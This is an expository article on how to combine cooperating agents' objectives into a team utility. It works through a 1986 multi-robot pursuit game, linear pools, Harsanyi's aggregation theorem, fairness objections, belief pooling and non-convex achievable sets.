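# Designing a team utility for cooperating agents: adding up members' objectives, non-convex alternatives, and the balance between local and global goals

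## The design problem, and the pursuit game that shows it

A team utility scores each possible outcome of a group's joint action by how good it is for the group as a whole. Designers need one whenever several agents must act together, whether they are robots chasing an intruder or programs working through the same pile of contracts. The task is then to find the combination of actions that scores highest and have every agent carry out its part. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what goes into the score, because the members usually have objectives of their own. A robot should help catch the intruder, but it should also avoid wrecking itself. Any rule for combining such objectives determines, explicitly or not, whose losses count and how much.

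A designer can fail in two opposite ways. Members may destroy themselves for others' gain if they obey the team utility without reservation, or they may pass up a joint plan that all of them would have preferred because each follows only its own objectives. Hager and Durrant-Whyte (1986), in *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, described both failures in a simulated pursuit game. The game is simple enough to be a good starting point, but describing it properly requires a few terms.

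### Basic terms

An *agent*, or member of a team, is anything that chooses between options, such as a robot that carries crates in a warehouse. An *action* is one of those options, such as turning into the left aisle. The *member utility* measures how good an outcome is by one agent's own objective. For the robot, this might be the number of crates it delivers, minus a penalty for motor wear. The *team utility* measures the same outcome for the whole fleet, for example by the total number of crates that reach the lorry on time. Designers often compute the team utility from the member utilities, but they don't have to. The fleet's crate total doesn't include motor wear, so a plan that burns out a motor can still score well.

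In PettingZoo's *Pursuit*, a standard test environment for learning agents, one setting controls part of this choice. Eight pursuers chase thirty randomly moving evaders on a 16-by-16 grid with an obstacle in the middle, and each pursuer sees only the 7-by-7 patch around it. When pursuers surround an evader, each of them earns 5 points. The setting determines whether rewards stay with the pursuers that earned them or go to all eight. The chase follows the same rules either way, but a pursuer on the far side of the grid benefits from the capture only if rewards are shared.

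A joint decision is *Pareto-optimal* when no other joint decision makes one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose two robots share a charger. A schedule that keeps the charger in use all night is Pareto-optimal, because more time for one robot means less for the other. The schedule would not be Pareto-optimal if it left the charger idle for an hour that either robot could use. Pareto-optimality is defined using each member's utility, so it doesn't require a team utility.

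A joint decision is *person-by-person optimal* when no member can raise the team utility by changing only its own action. For example, two robots meet in a narrow corridor. If both keep left, the team scores 10; if both keep right, it scores 6, because that side is slower; if they choose different sides, they collide and the team scores 0. Keeping right is person-by-person optimal because either robot would cause a collision by switching alone, even though the team would score 10 if both switched. Malikopoulos (2021) notes in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* that person-by-person optimality is necessary but not sufficient for a decision to be the best for the team.

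The gap matters in practice because a common way to solve a team problem is to improve one member's strategy at a time, holding the others fixed, until no member can improve the result alone. In the corridor, this procedure may stop at 6. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) prove in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* that the gap closes when each member picks from a bounded convex range, such as any speed between two limits, and the team's cost is a smooth convex function of all the choices together. A choice between left and right does not meet the first condition, and neither do many robot decisions, such as which side of an obstacle to pass on.

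The last two terms describe how far a member serves the team. Under *global control*, every member acts to maximise the team utility, whatever happens to that member. The crate robot drives through a flooded aisle because the fleet gains more from the delivery than it loses from one ruined motor. Under a *local rule*, a member acts only on its own information and utility. Each robot heads for the nearest crate it can see, so two of them arrive at the same one.

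### Sharing a goal without sharing information

Economists developed the first theory of teams. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may hold different information. McGuire's *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* (1961) is an early application to the sales force of a wholesale bakery.

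Team theory defines a team as having no conflicts of interest, but its members can still struggle to decide well when each holds different information. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured this difficulty for agents built on language models. They took decision problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering and isolated, for each one, a set of facts that were each necessary and together sufficient for the right answer. They either gave all the facts to one model or divided them among a team whose members had to communicate and all worked for the same payoff. Averaged over eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. When the members also had to find their facts in the source documents, the rate fell by a further 19.9 points. None of this loss comes from a badly chosen team utility or from members with aims of their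 own, so designers can't remove it by getting the objectives right.

Objectives become an additional problem as soon as members have something to lose. Xu and colleagues give two everyday cases: shippers who accept longer transport times to lower the cost of the whole network, and wireless devices that use their own energy to help transmit data. In both, the best result for the team requires a sacrifice that some members may refuse to make. A model in which members have no interests apart from the team's cannot represent that refusal.

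### The 1986 pursuit game

Greg Hager and Hugh Durrant-Whyte worked at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, where they mainly studied how a robot should combine readings from a camera and a touch sensor when the two conflict. They treated the sensors as members of a team with a manager. Exact solutions to such problems are often too hard to find, so they built a simulation to test approximate ones.

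The simulation extends the homicidal chauffeur, a puzzle Rufus Isaacs posed in 1951, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slow but nimble pedestrian. The original has one pursuer and one evader, each knows exactly where the other is, and the score is the time until capture. Hager and Durrant-Whyte replaced the single players with teams that lack this exact knowledge.

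The robots move at constant speed on a flat field that may contain obstacles, and they control their motion only by changing their heading. Pursuers turn at a limited rate, so they need room to turn around, while evaders can turn on the spot. Each robot has a sensor that measures the range and direction of anything it detects within a limited distance and a limited cone, and the robot can choose where to point it. A pursuer eliminates an evader by getting close enough or, in some versions, by shooting at it, where missed shots may carry a penalty. The game ends when the pursuers have eliminated every evader.

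Each team also has an executive, a central program that combines what the members have sensed into one shared picture. It also computes the team utility, which it offers to the members as an incentive to cooperate. In each round, the members take their readings, the executive combines them and makes its offer, the members decide, and then everything moves one step. Whether a member has to accept the offer depends on the control method. Hager and Durrant-Whyte tried three methods, all for controlling the direction of travel. They left noisy readings and the aiming of sensors to later work.

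With purely local control, each pursuer used its own sensor and its own rule, which was to chase whatever came into view and avoid any obstacle. The paper calls this the obvious strategy but objects that it ignores the centre and so may miss a chance for the members to cooperate for common benefit.

The opposite method gave the team complete global information and a team utility called a linear pool, which is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In practice, the executive picked an evader and the members went after it "at all costs". This method served purely global objectives and destroyed the pursuers in the process. Hager and Durrant-Whyte do not say what destroyed them, but obstacles are the only danger to a pursuer in the game as they describe it.

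The remaining method mixed global and local information, using a "nonconvex utility structure". Roughly, this combines objectives so that, when they lie far apart, following one of them is better than any compromise. Suppose a pursuer's target is straight behind a pillar. Driving on serves the chase and swerving protects the robot, but a heading halfway between may clip the pillar and achieve neither. In the mixed method, the executive still pooled the information about evaders and offered an incentive to chase a particular one, but each member also computed its own incentive to avoid obstacles in its path. In a screenshot, some pursuers, labeled P-D, disagree with the team and steer around an obstacle, while the others, labeled P-A, follow the executive's order and continue the chase.

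The evidence consists of that picture and a few sentences about behaviour. Hager and Durrant-Whyte report no capture rates, capture times or count of lost pursuers, so we can't tell whether the mixed teams caught more evaders than the obedient ones or merely lost fewer robots. They also give no formula for the mixed method, so any precise version of it is a reconstruction. They describe the work as a first experience with such a mix, call the initial experiments promising, and concede that one could easily have developed the same methods without team theory.

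Even with numbers, the comparison would have been hard to interpret, because switching from the local method to the linear pool both gives members the team's information and takes away their own objectives. None of the three arrangements separates these effects by having members share all their information but still decide by their own utilities. If pursuers under purely local control missed chances to cooperate, it may have been only because they couldn't see what their teammates saw.

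The destruction of pursuers under the linear pool also has two possible explanations. Each pursuer's utility may have included the harm of hitting an obstacle, but that harm may have been outweighed in the sum. Or the utilities may have covered only the chase, in which case any pool, linear or not, would have sent the robots into obstacles. The phrase "purely global objectives" suggests the second explanation, though the description is too short to be sure. In the first case, the designer needs to change how the pool combines the utilities, and in the second, to add the missing loss to the members' utilities.

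Recent pursuit studies do publish the missing kind of detail. Mao, Wang and Peng (2026), in *OGR-MARL*, simulated four unmanned boats hunting an evader in a port waterway. Two are fast interceptors, which alone can make the capture, and two are slow scouts with a long view; all four share one estimate of where the evader is. In training, each boat's reward follows an explicit formula:

reward of boat *i* = λ × (its own reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward of all four)

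At λ = 1 a boat learns only from its own results, and at λ = 0 only from the team's. The best version caught the evader in 75 of 100 test episodes, against 35 for a controller that followed fixed rules and 14 for the same learning method without the rules to guide it. But this result can't be credited to the blend of individual and team reward, because the reported tests never vary λ. They remove other parts of the reward, such as the penalty for breaking the port's traffic rules, without which captures fall to 31. The blend also acts only while the boats learn, whereas the 1986 pursuers weighed the team's incentive against their own when they chose what to do. So this study doesn't answer the exact question that Hager and Durrant-Whyte raised with their picture either.

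### Altruistic and antagonistic teams

The control methods reflect two ideas of what it means to belong to a team. In what Hager and Durrant-Whyte call an *altruistic* team, every member aims to maximise the team utility regardless of personal loss. They find this reading in Marschak and Radner and in the control theorists Ho and Chu, and they add that in such a team personal loss "is not even defined". The name is therefore slightly misleading, since an altruist knows what they are giving up, while a member of this kind of team has no measure of personal loss.

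In an *antagonistic* team, each member has a personal utility as well as an interest in the team. If it agrees to cooperate, the team utility applies to it. Otherwise, it falls back on its personal utility. A rational member joins only if it gains by joining. Despite the name, the members need not be hostile.

That right is useful even when the members, such as sensors, have no interests of their own. A sensor's reading may be wrong or impossible to reconcile with the others. An antagonistic team can leave such a sensor out of the consensus, but an altruistic team cannot. Hager and Durrant-Whyte therefore treat their sensors as an antagonistic team and derive a test for when its members can agree, based on how far apart their observations lie.

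To judge whether it gains by joining, a member must measure what the team offers and what it could have alone in the same units. To add up several members' utilities, the designer also needs one member's point to be worth as much as another's, or a weight that converts between them. Assuming such a common scale may be harmless for robots of the same make, but it is a much stronger assumption for a camera and a touch sensor, or for agents that work for different people.

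### Three pursuers and five results

An invented example, with made-up numbers, brings these ideas together. Three pursuers, A, B and C, are chasing one evader. They can close in at once through a dangerous gap, which gives a quick capture but destroys whichever pursuer goes in front. They can take a detour together, which is slower but safe. Or each can hunt alone.

| Joint decision | A | B | C | Total |
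|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close chase, A in front | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Close chase, B in front | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Close chase, C in front | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Detour together | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Each hunts alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A purely local rule leads each pursuer to hunt alone. This plan isn't Pareto-optimal, because the detour gives every pursuer 2 points more. The plans in the other four rows are all Pareto-optimal. Moving from a chase to the detour greatly helps one pursuer but takes 4 points from each of the other two, and moving back does the reverse. The Pareto test therefore rules out the worst plan but can't settle the choice that matters, between a chase and the detour.

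Global control makes that choice by comparing the plans' team utility. If the team utility is the plain total, the chase wins by 20 to 18, and one pursuer drives to its destruction so that the team can gain 2 points. Compared with the detour, that pursuer loses 6 points, which is more than either teammate gains, but the two teammates together gain 8. An altruistic team would carry out this plan without objection.

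An antagonistic team might not choose the chase, depending on what a member compares. Suppose A is the one who would go in front, and each member can get 4 by hunting alone. Then (4, 4, 4) is the *disagreement point*, what each member gets if it does not join the team's decision. If A compares its own outcomes, it refuses the chase, which gives it 0, but accepts the detour, which gives it 6. Hager and Durrant-Whyte state a different condition, that a member cooperates when the *team* utility exceeds its personal utility. With a linear pool that weights the three pursuers equally, the chase is worth 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, to the team. That is more than 4, so by their condition A agrees to go in front. The right to decline protects A only if A receives the team utility, as it would a payment, or if A uses its own outcome in the comparison.

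## Adding up the members' objectives: the linear pool

The score that sent pursuer A through the gap was a linear pool, the simplest way to turn several members' utilities into one number. Hager and Durrant-Whyte write it as

L = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ add up to 1

or L = Σ λᵢuᵢ for short. Here uᵢ is member *i*'s utility and λᵢ is its weight. With three weights of 1/3, L is the plain average.

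They require any pool, linear or not, to meet three conditions. *Unanimity* requires L to rise whenever one member's utility rises and the others stay the same. This excludes a pool that ignores a member or counts its gain as a loss. Their definition of the linear pool is slightly too broad because it allows a weight of zero, which would ignore a member.

*No dictator* excludes a pool that copies one member's utility, as happens when that member has a weight of 1. Hager and Durrant-Whyte write this as the requirement that L not equal any uⱼ. They must mean equal for every possible outcome, because the detour gives each of the three pursuers 6, so their average is also 6. The condition then adds nothing to unanimity, which already excludes a pool that copies one member and ignores the others.

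*Indifference* requires L to score two decisions equally if every member gets the same utility from both. This excludes team goals that go beyond the members' own. Ten crates with 2 points of motor wear and eight crates with none both give the crate robot a utility of 8, but a fleet goal that counts only crates ranks the first result higher. Hager and Durrant-Whyte concede that teams with such goals need further study.

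Many formulas besides a weighted sum meet these conditions, such as the product of the members' utilities when they are all positive. Choosing a weighted sum therefore requires a further argument.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about the welfare of a society, but the reasoning applies to any team. It has three premises:

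1. Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The team also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the team.

A lottery here is any option with an uncertain result, such as a plan with a 70% chance of capture. Its expected utility is the sum of each possible result's utility times its probability. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the conditions an agent's preferences must meet to fit this rule. The agent can compare any two options, and its comparisons never run in a circle. Mixing the same chance of a third option into both doesn't change which one it prefers, a condition called *independence*. A small enough chance of any result, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

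From the three premises it follows that the team's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people who divide some fruit, and the same steps work for two robots, A and B. Score each robot from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best. Score the team from 0 when both robots are at their worst to 1 when both are at their best, and write T(a, b) for the team's utility when A gets *a* and B gets *b*. Now compare two coin tosses:

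- *Together*: on heads, A gets *a* and B gets *b*; on tails, both get 0.
- *Apart*: on heads, A gets *a* and B gets 0; on tails, A gets 0 and B gets *b*.

In both tosses A has an even chance of *a* or 0, and B has an even chance of *b* or 0. Each robot is indifferent between the tosses, so the team must be too. Because the team goes by expected utility, this means

½ T(a, b) + ½ × 0 = ½ T(a, 0) + ½ T(0, b), and so T(a, b) = T(a, 0) + T(0, b).

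The remaining step uses what the scores mean. If A's score for an outcome is 0.6, then A is indifferent between that outcome and a 60% chance of its best outcome with a 40% chance of its worst. B gets 0 either way, so the team is indifferent as well, and T(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × T(1, 0). The same holds for any other score and for B. Writing λ_A for T(1, 0) and λ_B for T(0, 1) gives

T(a, b) = λ_A × a + λ_B × b.

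Since T(1, 1) = 1, the two weights add up to one, and this is the linear pool.

The proof assumes that there are outcomes in which one robot does well and the other badly, in any combination. Harsanyi didn't state this assumption until 1992, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out. The theorem still holds without it, but then more than one set of weights may fit.

The premises also leave the sign of the weights open. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) show in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that the indifference premise alone allows a weight to be zero or negative, and a negative weight means the team counts a member's gain as a loss. To get positive weights, the team must also prefer an option whenever some member prefers it and no member objects. This requirement is close to the unanimity condition of 1986, so Harsanyi's main addition to those conditions is that the team must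 treat risk as an expected-utility maximiser would.

### What the utilities measure

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being. The utilities in the theorem come from preferences between lotteries, and the proof does not show that they also measure how well off anyone is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap between utility and well-being with a utility that equals the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, the total is about 3.2. Adding utilities therefore favours the equal division, although both divisions contain 10 units of well-being. The theorem is equally compatible with this extra concern for the worse off and with utilitarianism.

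The same gap can change which plan the three pursuers should choose. Suppose their points are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, so that a pursuer is indifferent between the detour, worth 6, and a 60% chance of 10 with a 40% chance of destruction. Then the chase beats the detour by 20 to 18. But suppose the points only count the evaders each robot can expect to catch later, and its utility is the square root of that count. Then the detour beats the chase by about 7.3 to 6.3, so a designer can't use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up the raw points.

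Greaves (2017) replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Sen's objection assumes a quantity that may not exist. In an analogy that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from her, a warehouse worker can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in the doorway, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. Greaves argues that "well-being" likewise had no settled unit before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to choose one, and his choice makes the sum the right formula.

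Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent measure of well-being. They suppose that an observer ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume only that each person's well-being and lottery-based utility rank those outcomes in the same order. They then extend the observer's ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises, so the ranking of riskless outcomes must also follow a sum of utilities. If outcomes vary continuously and each person's well-being can change independently of the others', both sums can represent that ranking only if each person's well-being and utility scales differ only in unit and zero point. Any team that meets the premises must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

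This reply doesn't cover a team with only five plans, because five plans don't form a continuous range. But designers can avoid the problem more easily than philosophers can, because they write the members' utilities themselves and can set each number by asking which gambles the robot should accept. Doing so links the team's attitude to risk with its attitude to inequality, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise. A designer who wants the team to avoid very uneven results must make each member equally cautious about its own risks or give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

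### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the team itself should maximise expected utility. Suppose two people want something that can't be divided, and giving it to either would be equally good. Many people think it better to toss a coin than to simply give it to one of them, since the toss gives both a chance. A team that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss, because if each outcome has a value of ½, the toss also has an expected value of ½.

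Changing the weights doesn't help, because the conflict is with the independence condition. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises Diamond's example and shows that even very weak requirements to give people a fair chance are inconsistent with that condition. For the pursuers, the good is a place at the back. With equal weights, the pool gives the same value to sending A to the front as to drawing lots.

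One reply is to count the procedure as part of the outcome. If a member minds being sent to the front by order more than by lot, the two outcomes have different utilities, and the team can prefer drawing lots without breaking any premise. But redescribing outcomes in this way can explain away almost any counterexample to the theory.

Another reply is that if the team prefers a toss to sending A to the front, it should toss again once the coin has picked A, and so on without end. To stop, it must take into account that A already had a fair chance, and then it is no longer judging only by what can still happen.

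The objection is weak for identical robots with one owner, because the owner bears the loss whichever robot goes in front. It is much stronger when the agents act for different people and the same person's agent repeatedly ends up in front.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio λ_A/λ_B is how many points of B's utility the team will give up to gain one point of A's. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, A gaining one point makes up for B losing two.

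The same arithmetic applies when a single agent has several objectives. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes two commuters who can each take a taxi or a train. The train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. The taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, but the commuters can split the fare if both take it. Compared with the train, a taxi saves 20 minutes and costs an extra 5 if shared or 15 if not. A commuter who values a minute at 0.50 will share a taxi but won't take one alone, because that is worthwhile only if a minute is worth more than 0.75.

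Rădulescu and colleagues also distinguish commuters who judge every trip from those who judge the month's average. With fixed weights on time and money, the two judgments agree, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. They can differ under other utilities, such as one for a commuter who must never be late.

Minutes and money at least have known units. A member's utility doesn't, because a robot ranks every lottery exactly as before if the designer adds 100 to all its utilities or multiplies them by 3. Adding 100 doesn't affect the team's choice either, since it raises the score of every plan by the same amount. Multiplying can reverse the choice. Suppose only A is close enough to lead the way through the gap, so the team must choose between these two plans:

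| Joint decision | A | B | C | Total | Total with A's points tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close chase, A in front | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Detour together | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 |

A's preferences haven't changed, but the team now takes the detour. The designer could undo the change by cutting A's weight to a third of each teammate's. Choosing a weight is therefore the same decision as choosing a unit, and "equal weights" means nothing until the utilities share a scale. Greaves notes that separate rankings of lotteries don't supply such a scale, because they don't compare one person with another.

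Even a shared scale doesn't guarantee a result that people would accept. Weerahandi and Zidek (1981), in *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, discuss two people who must divide 100 chips. One can cash each chip for $1 and the other for $99. The natural division, they suggest, gives 99 chips to the first person and one to the second, so that each receives $99. A linear pool that adds up dollars with equal weights gives all 100 chips to the second person, because that person gets more money for each chip. If the designer instead scores each person from 0 for no chips to 1 for all of them, every division gets the same total, so this scale doesn't single out the natural division either.

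### Setting the scale and the weights

When one organisation owns all the agents, money is often a workable unit. The designer can price a capture, a lost robot and a minute of delay, and add up the prices. This makes the exchange rates easy to inspect and dispute. But the team will be neutral about financial risk unless the designer converts the prices into utilities that reflect how much risk the owner will accept.

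A common alternative is to score each member from 0 at its worst available result to 1 at its best. This still compares members, because it assumes that everyone's full range matters equally, so a robot that risks a scratched bumper counts as much as one that risks destruction. The scores also depend on the list of options. Adding a terrible plan that nobody would choose may stretch one robot's range, which shrinks the differences between its other scores and can change which of the old plans wins.

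The proof of Harsanyi's theorem suggests a more direct way to find the weights. The designer compares an outcome in which A is at its best and every other member is at its worst with a gamble in which either everyone is at their best or everyone is at their worst. A's weight is the probability of everyone being at their best that makes the gamble as good as the first outcome. The designer repeats the comparison for each member.

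The answers also show whether a linear pool is suitable, because a linear pool requires them to add up to one. A designer who thinks losing two of three robots is nearly as bad as losing all three might answer 0.1 for each robot. These answers add up to only 0.3, so no linear pool can represent that judgement.

Another method is to ask how many members would have to receive a small benefit to match one member who receives a large one. Health economists use a version of it called the person trade-off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk warn that it assumes benefits add up across people. It can therefore help a designer who has already decided to add the members' objectives, but it is not evidence for adding them.

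### Which plans a linear pool can select

If all the weights are positive, any plan with the highest score is Pareto-optimal. Suppose plan *x* has the highest score but another plan, *y*, makes some member better off and none worse off. Moving from *x* to *y* changes the score by the sum of each member's weight times its gain. None of these terms is negative and at least one is positive, so *y* has a higher score than *x*, which contradicts the assumption. The proof fails if a member's weight is zero, because the team could then reduce that member's utility without lowering the score.

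The reverse does not hold: a plan can be Pareto-optimal without winning under any weights. The pursuers' detour is such a plan.

With equal weights, the pool picks a close chase but doesn't determine who goes in front. If the executive breaks ties by taking the first plan on its list, A goes to the front in every such chase.

Changing the weights only changes who goes in front. The detour gives everyone 6, and the weights add up to one, so it always scores 6. The chase with A in front gives 10 to B and to C, so it scores

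10λ_B + 10λ_C = 10(1 − λ_A).

For the detour to win, 6 must be greater than 10(1 − λ_A), which requires λ_A to be above 0.4. By the same reasoning, λ_B and λ_C must also be above 0.4. The three weights would then add up to more than 1.2, but they must add up to 1, so no weights select the detour. Even a tie is impossible, because it would require each weight to be at least 0.4.

Raising a member's weight protects that member but puts a teammate in front instead. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the chase with A in front scores 5, while the chases with B or C in front score 7.5 each. The best chase always puts a member with the lowest weight in front. The lowest weight is at most 1/3, so that chase scores at least 6.7.

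This limits a popular way to put off choosing the weights. Rădulescu and colleagues recommend that designers who don't yet know a user's utility function compute a *coverage set*, which contains at least one best plan for every function the user might have. This is useful when prices may change before planning is complete, or when patients can't easily state in advance how they would trade a better chance of cure against side effects but can choose from a list of treatments. If the designer assumes that the unknown function is linear, the result is a *convex coverage set*, which for the pursuers consists of the three close chases. A user who picks from that list never sees the detour, so a designer who wants to offer it must show all the Pareto-optimal plans instead.

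The detour loses because of its position relative to the other available outcomes, not because of a flaw in the detour itself. A joint lottery over who goes first would change that comparison.

### When members hold different beliefs

So far the members have agreed on how likely each outcome is. Harsanyi's theorem depends on this agreement because its lotteries have known probabilities. If members disagree about these probabilities as well as their objectives, they may all prefer the same option for incompatible reasons.

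For example, two delivery robots, A and B, can swap routes, and the result depends on whether a bridge is open. A is 90% sure it is open, and B is 90% sure it is closed. The numbers below are their gains from swapping.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Expected gain by the robot's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | +10 | −12 | +7.8 |
| Robot B | −12 | +10 | +7.8 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

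Both robots want to swap, but a team that weights them equally and has a single belief about the bridge will refuse, whatever that belief is, because the total is −2 in either case.

Unequal weights could fix this case, but there is no general fix. A *Bayesian* agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and maximises expected utility. In 1989, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane considered two such agents who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. They asked whether a third Bayesian ranking could respect every preference the two share, and found that only the agents' own rankings do. A team that insists on a Bayesian ranking that respects all shared preferences must therefore adopt one member's ranking. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), by the same three researchers, allowed the value of a prize to depend on the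 state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain, but the conditions for a compromise were still very restrictive.

A team can respond in several ways, the easiest of which is to share evidence before voting. If the robots disagree only because they have seen different things, an executive that combines their observations, as in the 1986 game, may remove the disagreement. If it does, Harsanyi's premises apply again. Sharing evidence does not help if the robots interpret the same evidence differently.

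The team can also let each member compute its expected utility from its own beliefs, then take a weighted average of the results. This respects unanimous preferences, so the robots swap routes. But the team no longer has one belief about the bridge. In effect, A's gains count nine times as much as B's if the bridge is open, and the reverse holds if it is closed. Each member has most influence in the situations it considers most likely, even if its beliefs are wrong.

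The team can instead use one set of probabilities and one set of weights, and accept that it will sometimes overrule every member. This seems the better policy for the swap, because whatever state the bridge turns out to be in, one robot will lose more than the other gains. The policy is harder to defend when the robots act for different owners who have a right to make their own bets.

### Pooling probabilities

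To settle on one set of probabilities, the team needs a different kind of pool. The *linear opinion pool*, which the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed in 1961, is a weighted average of probabilities, with weights that again add up to one. If two equally weighted robots put the chance that the bridge is open at 90% and 10%, the pooled probability is 50%.

The formula has the same form as the pool of utilities, and Hager and Durrant-Whyte call both an opinion pool. The two nearly coincide for their sensors, because they define the utility of an estimate as the likelihood of the sensor's reading if that estimate were true. They are quite different for the pursuers, since averaging two beliefs about where an evader is gives no basis for deciding whose destruction the team should accept.

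Weerahandi and Zidek explain that a pool of probabilities is enough for a team decision only when the members have the same utilities. The executive can then work out the best action as if the pooled probabilities were its own. They cite a proof by Michael Bacharach that no such procedure exists when utilities differ and the group must be sufficiently coherent.

The average has other drawbacks even when everyone wants the same thing. Hager and Durrant-Whyte note that opinions don't reinforce one another. For example, two independent sensors might start from even odds and each arrive at an 80% chance of an obstacle. Their combined evidence supports a probability of about 94%, but the pool stays at 80%.

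Another problem is that the answer depends on whether the team pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both robots learn something that is four times as likely if the bridge is open as if it is closed. They reach 80% if they pool first, but about 64% if they update first. Weerahandi and Zidek discuss a geometric alternative, which raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product. With equal weights, it gives 80% in either order.

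But the geometric pool can give poor results when opinions are far apart. Weerahandi and Zidek describe two people who estimate the same quantity, one at 0 and the other at 100, each with an uncertainty of about one unit. The geometric pool peaks at 50, a value that both consider practically impossible. The linear pool has peaks near 0 and 100, and with equal weights it favors neither.

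## Testing whether a compromise exists

Before choosing a pool, a designer can check for two problems by looking at the range of results the team can produce. The pool may be unable to select a good compromise, as when no linear pool selects the pursuers' detour even though it gives every member a decent result. It may also produce a compromise that no member believes, such as the geometric pool's easily computed estimate of 50.

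### The achievable set

The *achievable set* contains every combination of member utilities that the team's available joint decisions can produce. For two members, A and B, it can be plotted with A's utility on the horizontal axis, B's on the vertical axis, and a dot for each joint decision. A decision is Pareto-optimal if every other dot is lower than its own, further left, or in the same place.

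A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled circle is convex, but a crescent isn't. Separate dots never form a convex set, because the space between them isn't part of the set.

On this drawing, all points to which a linear pool gives the same score lie on one straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. If a ruler held at that slope slides towards the upper right, the last dot it touches has the highest score. If the upper-right edge of the set bulges outwards everywhere, each point on the edge is the last one touched at some slope. If the edge has a dent, the points between its two tips are never the last ones touched, whatever the slope.

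*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that goes back to White (1982). Three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three are Pareto-optimal, but under a linear pool (1, 1) scores 1 whatever the weights, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. The survey also describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, but there may be no mineral prices at which that site earns the most.

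*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) gives a general proof that filling in the dents of a set doesn't raise the highest score a linear pool can find there, because that score always occurs at a tip. A point inside a dent therefore scores lower than some tip under every set of weights. The paper applies this result to a scheduling problem for drones that run computing jobs. The achievable set in that problem has dents because the scheduler must send each job to one place or another, and because the power a drone needs for flight doesn't simply rise with speed.

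Some objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses, the software that lets a language model act as an agent. In early rounds on SecRepoBench, a benchmark for writing secure code, the search found two harnesses, each better than the other on one of two objectives. By the last round, a single harness was best on both. Any weighted sum with positive weights would select it, so a designer should plot the options before worrying about non-convexity.

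### Three meanings of "non-convex"

Writers on teams use "non-convex" to describe three different things, and Hager and Durrant-Whyte switch between them without saying so. One is the shape of the achievable set, as above.

The team utility can also have more than one peak as the team's actions vary. Suppose two robots with identical utilities carry a beam past a pillar. Passing on the left is good, passing on the right is slightly better, and steering for the middle is a disaster. A search that starts on the left may never find the higher peak on the right. But the robots have nothing to compromise about, because their utilities are always equal. If one robot's utility is plotted against the other's, every result lies on one diagonal line, and the set of results is convex if their heading can vary continuously. This team needs a better search method.

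A compromise can also be a rule that switches between objectives, such as one that has a pursuer chase its target until an obstacle appears and then avoid the obstacle.

The terminology is also confusing because the convenient shape depends on the sign. Engineers who minimise a cost want a convex function, shaped like a bowl, while a team that maximises a utility wants a *concave* one, shaped like a hill. The achievable set should be convex in either case. Any dent in it comes from how the members' utilities depend on the decision, because a linear pool is only a weighted sum of those utilities.

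### Two members with different targets

Suppose A and B must agree on a single number θ, such as the point along a road where they will meet. Each member *i* has a target θᵢ and the utility

uᵢ = exp(−½(θ − θᵢ)²).

This equals 1 at the target, 0.61 one unit away, 0.14 two units away and 0.01 three units away. The table compares meeting at the midpoint with meeting at one member's target.

| Distance between targets | Each member's utility at the midpoint | Utilities at one member's target | Average at that target |
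|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.755 | 1 and 0.325 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 1 and 0.135 | 0.568 |
| 2.5 | 0.458 | 1 and 0.044 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 1 and 0.0003 | 0.500 |

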